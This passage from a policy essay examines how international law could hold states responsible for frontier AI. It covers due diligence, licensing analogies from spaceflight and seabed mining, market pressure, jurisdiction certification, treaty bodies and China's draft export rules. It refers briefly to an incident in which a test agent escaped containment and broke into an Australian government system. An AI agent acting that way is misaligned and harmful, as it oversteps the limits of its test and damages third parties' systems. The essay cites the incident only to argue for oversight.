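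But the opinion is not binding, and like *Pulp Mills* it concerns the environment. Governments disagree about whether the same duty covers computer intrusions. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed it only as a voluntary norm, and in 2021 Britain said state practice had not yet established a specific legal duty of due diligence in cyberspace.

Even if the duty applies, Australia would have a weak claim over the June incident. The harm was small, and there is no sign that American officials knew about the test. A claim over a similar incident in 2027 would be stronger, because the US government now knows that agents can escape from tests and attack strangers. If Congress still had not passed a law requiring developers to contain their agents, the US would find it hard to argue that it had used "all the means at its disposal" to prevent the harm.

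Australia would also have trouble getting a court to hear its claim. The United States has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice since 1986, so Australia would need US consent or a treaty that sends such disputes to the court. Without a court to hear the claim, Australia could take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes the United States. But it would be deciding for itself that the United States had failed, and would be legally responsible for the countermeasures if it was wrong.

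### A duty to require permission

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted draft articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. They are the closest thing to an international rule requiring licences. Under Article 6, a state must require prior authorisation for any such activity on its territory, and for any major change to it. Existing activities need authorisation too. If the operator breaks the terms, the state must act, and end the authorisation if necessary.

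The other articles describe how the state should reach its decision:

1. It assesses the risk of harm abroad.
2. If the risk is significant, it notifies the countries likely to be affected and sends them its information.
3. It waits up to six months for their replies.
4. It consults them if they ask. If they cannot agree, it may still approve the activity, but it must take their interests into account.
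5. It warns them without delay if an emergency occurs.

The definition of risk suits frontier AI well because it includes a low probability of disastrous harm, but the procedure suits it badly. A dam threatens the countries downstream, while a model that can attack computers threatens every country with computers, so the state would have to notify almost every country. Six months is also half the useful life of the model in the earlier invented example.

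The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". They probably don't cover an agent that copies files from a server in Australia, but they might cover one that damages a power station. They also never became a treaty. The UN General Assembly has commended them to governments, which remain free to ignore Article 6, though some of the other articles reflect customary law. The United States does not follow Article 6 for AI, since it requires no permission to train or release a frontier model.

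### Licences for spaceflight

Governments have accepted a binding version of this rule for spaceflight. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities in space by the appropriate state. It also makes states internationally responsible for what their companies do there, which removes the main obstacle to Australia's claim over Medicare.

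A later treaty, the Liability Convention of 1972, makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground whether or not it was careless. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. The rule also covers private launches, so a government that approves one puts its own money at risk. This helps explain why American launch licences require insurance that protects the government too.

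No international body checks whether a national licence is strict enough or whether companies comply with it, which is the weak point of the international backstop. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to approve four satellites from Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, because they were too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them from India a month later. It eventually paid $900,000 to settle the case, but by then the satellites were in orbit. An AI developer could similarly train a model in a foreign data centre, which would be harder to detect than a rocket launch.

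### Licences for the deep seabed

Seabed mining beyond national waters is subject to an international check as well as a national one. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company needs both a state to sponsor it and a contract with the International Seabed Authority, and either the state or the Authority can refuse.

Nauru, a Pacific island state with roughly 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a seabed mining company but feared that it could not afford the damages if something went wrong. At its suggestion, the International Seabed Authority asked an international tribunal how far a sponsoring state is liable. In a 2011 advisory opinion, the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber said that a sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure led to the damage. The state must pass laws, supervise the company and enforce the rules, so a contract with the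 company is not enough. The standard of care rises with the danger of the activity and with new scientific knowledge.

Nauru had hoped for some allowance for poorer countries. The chamber generally held rich and poor sponsors to the same standard, because companies would otherwise set up wherever the rules were weakest. That is a good rule for AI as well, although a small country hosting a large data centre would then need expert staff it may not have.

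If the sponsoring state met its obligations and the company cannot pay, the victims may get nothing. The chamber suggested a trust fund for such cases. The Liability Convention protects victims on the ground better because the state must pay even if it was careful. For third parties harmed by AI, the best arrangement would combine the second, international approval required for seabed mining with the state liability used for spaceflight.

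If the United States or China stayed out of a double licence for AI, developers could avoid it by applying to that country alone. A seabed mining company has tried this. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention, and in April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law. Within a week, the US subsidiary of The Metals Company, whose group had previously relied on Nauru and Tonga as sponsors, applied for a permit to mine in international waters. The International Seabed Authority objected that no state could authorise this alone.

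### Who could act if a home state fails

Other governments have several ways to put pressure on a state that does not supervise its developers:

| Backstop | Who decides that the state has failed | What pressure follows | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing markets | Each importing government, for itself | Lost sales for the developer | The home state, by threatening to retaliate |
| Certifying countries | An international body, after an inspection | Lost trade with certified countries, and perhaps lost chips | Powerful members, if decisions need consensus |
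| A treaty body | Its governing board | A published finding, then sanctions by members | States that refuse to join or that leave |
| The Security Council | At least nine of its 15 members | Sanctions that bind every state | Any permanent member |

### Closing national markets

Foreign regulators have restricted an American product before the American regulator did. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, European authorities followed the next day, and the FAA grounded it on March 13. The foreign regulators only had to decide that the plane was not safe enough for their own airspace, without proving that the FAA had failed.

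In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Access returned about four weeks later, after the company had added privacy notices and an age check.

Those changes were cheap, and they protected users in Italy. Closing a market protects third parties less directly, because an internal agent can attack an Australian server even if nobody in Australia can buy the product. The government has to use access to its market as a lever, and a small market gives it a short one. Suppose that a developer earns $40 billion a year and that containing its internal tests properly would cost $1 billion a year. If 1% of its revenue came from Australia, it would lose only $400 million by leaving. If a group of countries with 25% of its revenue made the same demand, refusing would cost it $10 billion. (All these figures are invented.)

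In October, ministers introduced an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Elle Smith explains that under the amendment, the developer of an AI model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then sanction a developer that refused an inspection or a test. Smith complains that they tabled the clause at the last stage for substantial changes, leaving October 26 as the only real chance to debate it. On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed access to models among the powers the government lacked.

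The clause has a reasonable basis, because a country may ask more of a company whose product keeps its power stations running. But it gives less protection against a prototype that nobody supplies to Britain. And since British inspectors cannot enter an American laboratory on their own authority, Britain would have to rely on the sanction to persuade the company to cooperate.

Smith also worries that regulation delays access. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no law on frontier AI at the time, so licensing cannot explain the British figure, but introducing it could increase that figure.

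The greatest obstacle is retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A country hit by such tariffs could complain to the World Trade Organization, which has had no working appeals court since 2019, so the losing side can stall a ruling by appealing. A group as large as the EU may be able to bear this pressure, but Australia acting alone would have good reason to compromise.

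### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more organised form of market pressure. An international AI organisation would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. Each country would write and enforce its own rules, perhaps through licences, and inspectors would check whether the rules and their enforcement met the standards. Members would refuse imports that used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

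Checking how each state supervises AI developers needs far fewer international inspectors than checking every model, and developers would reveal fewer secrets to foreigners. It also fits the Medicare case, because inspectors would ask whether the United States had any system for supervising tests like OpenAI's.

In civil aviation, pressure from abroad has led a state to strengthen weak safety oversight. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' aviation regulators against international standards. In January 2014 it downgraded India for having too few qualified inspectors, which barred Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained the higher rating in April 2015.

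The proposal also drew on the Financial Action Task Force, which examines countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries whose controls have serious weaknesses. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's annual output. That puts severe pressure on a smaller economy. But the task force decides by consensus. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for finding out who really owns companies, but the task force never listed the country. Members suspended Russia in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but did not act on Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia.

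An AI organisation would face the same difficulty, but more severely. If it decertified the United States, members would have to give up the models that many of their companies use. They would have some leverage through hardware, because American developers rely on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. But Taiwan depends on American military support, and the Dutch machines contain American parts. Members would also struggle to enforce the import ban, since a customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design a car.

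Certification therefore looks most useful against a new centre of AI development with weak rules, and least useful against the countries where most frontier developers are today.

### A treaty body or the Security Council

No treaty body can inspect frontier developers or declare that a state has failed to supervise them. The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke argues that existing international instruments are too narrow, exclude too many countries or lack enforcement. Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the UN could at least broker agreements on particular cross-border problems.

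The British committee wants an international convention to set global rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes that the UN's scientific panel regularly review which models a binding treaty covers. The initial threshold would combine 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations with demonstrated capability. Stauffacher argues that rivals could accept such a rule because it would treat American, Chinese and open models alike. It is plausible that they would accept a treaty's wording for that reason, but they are less likely to accept inspections, which each would suspect of being a cover for spying.

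A treaty body can establish that a state has failed, but others have to apply the pressure. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model for such a body. Its board can find by majority vote, with no vetoes, that a state has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement. In February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December. North Korea, however, expelled inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

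The Security Council could act as the backstop if it found that a state's unsupervised AI threatened international peace. The United States and China could each veto such action, as permanent members have done over Syria. A Council member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes recommending a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions.

The Security Council could take a less confrontational approach and require every state to license the most dangerous AI models, without accusing any of them. It unanimously passed a similar resolution in 2004, which ordered every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. The United States and China would both have to support the new resolution, and they could still veto penalties for breaking it. Even so, the common rule would help countries that are willing to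 regulate but afraid of losing business to their neighbours.

### China's export rules and talks with the United States

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for frontier AI technology. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that the draft covers a model's weights as well as its source code and training methods. A model falls under it in any one of three cases:

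- the developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's ten best on measures such as overall performance, safety or how much people use it

No Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold by October 20, but four had more than two trillion parameters. The comment period was due to end in mid-November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register such exports in advance.

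The draft rules are the nearest thing to a government licence for the international release of frontier weights. Officials could use them to hold back an open-weight model that would help hackers abroad. But ChinaTalk attributes the controls on frontier models mainly to protecting Chinese intellectual property. Officials need not consider people in Australia who might be harmed, and they could also refuse to export a harmless model. The scope of the rules is uncertain because the ministries have not made clear when publishing weights counts as an export. Technology that is already public is exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final.

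The United States and China have also started to talk about AI. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They planned to hold their next exchange by November. A quick call through the incident channel could stop a government from mistaking an escaped agent for a military attack, but talks do not give either government a say over the other's developers. They also leave out countries such as Australia, although an agreement between the two could determine how well everyone else is protected.

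### Selective enforcement and access for poorer countries

Australia's record suggests that enforcement might be uneven. In February 2025 the Australian government banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from its systems because of the security risk. OpenAI's model broke into a government system, yet the company is not expected to face consequences. The cases differ, since officials feared that DeepSeek's data could reach the Chinese state, while OpenAI reported the break-in itself and apologised. But Australia depends on the United States for its defence, which gives it reasons to be gentler with American companies.

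Public criteria would reduce this bias. If Australia's rules suspended any developer that hid a serious intrusion for more than a month, officials would have to explain why they had spared an American company that did so. The criteria cannot remove the difference in power between the countries, but partial enforcement may still be worth having, because restricting one dangerous model protects people even if another escapes restriction. Such enforcement becomes harder to defend if governments use safety as an excuse to keep out foreign competitors.

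Market access is the most practical backstop at present, because great powers can block Security Council action and weaken certification but cannot stop the EU from setting conditions for its own market. It is also the backstop that offers the least to countries with small markets.

Oweke points out that cancer-detection systems trained on data from rich countries misdiagnose patients in the Global South. Those patients need protection, but their governments have little leverage over developers. If developers then withdraw from places where complying with local rules costs more than they earn there, the same patients also lose access to useful systems.

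Countries can also lose access to AI models because of decisions made abroad. The Australian committee heard evidence that foreign export controls can cut off even close allies, and in June 2026 American controls on Anthropic's models cut them off for 18 days. Many poorer countries rely on open-weight models from China, which Beijing's draft could make scarcer. A country without its own developers or data centres would have no replacement.

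Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject a binding treaty unless it guarantees them access. According to the UN figures he cites, 118 countries belong to none of the major international AI initiatives. He compares the bargain with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. He says many of those states feel they never received enough help. For AI, he suggests shared regional computing centres and public funding for open models, such as Switzerland's Apertus.

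Access of this kind does not have to include the most dangerous models. A health ministry can adapt a smaller open model to local languages, and does not need one that can break into well-defended networks. Computing centres and training programmes take years to build, so poorer countries would be wise to demand the money before they agree to close their markets to anyone.
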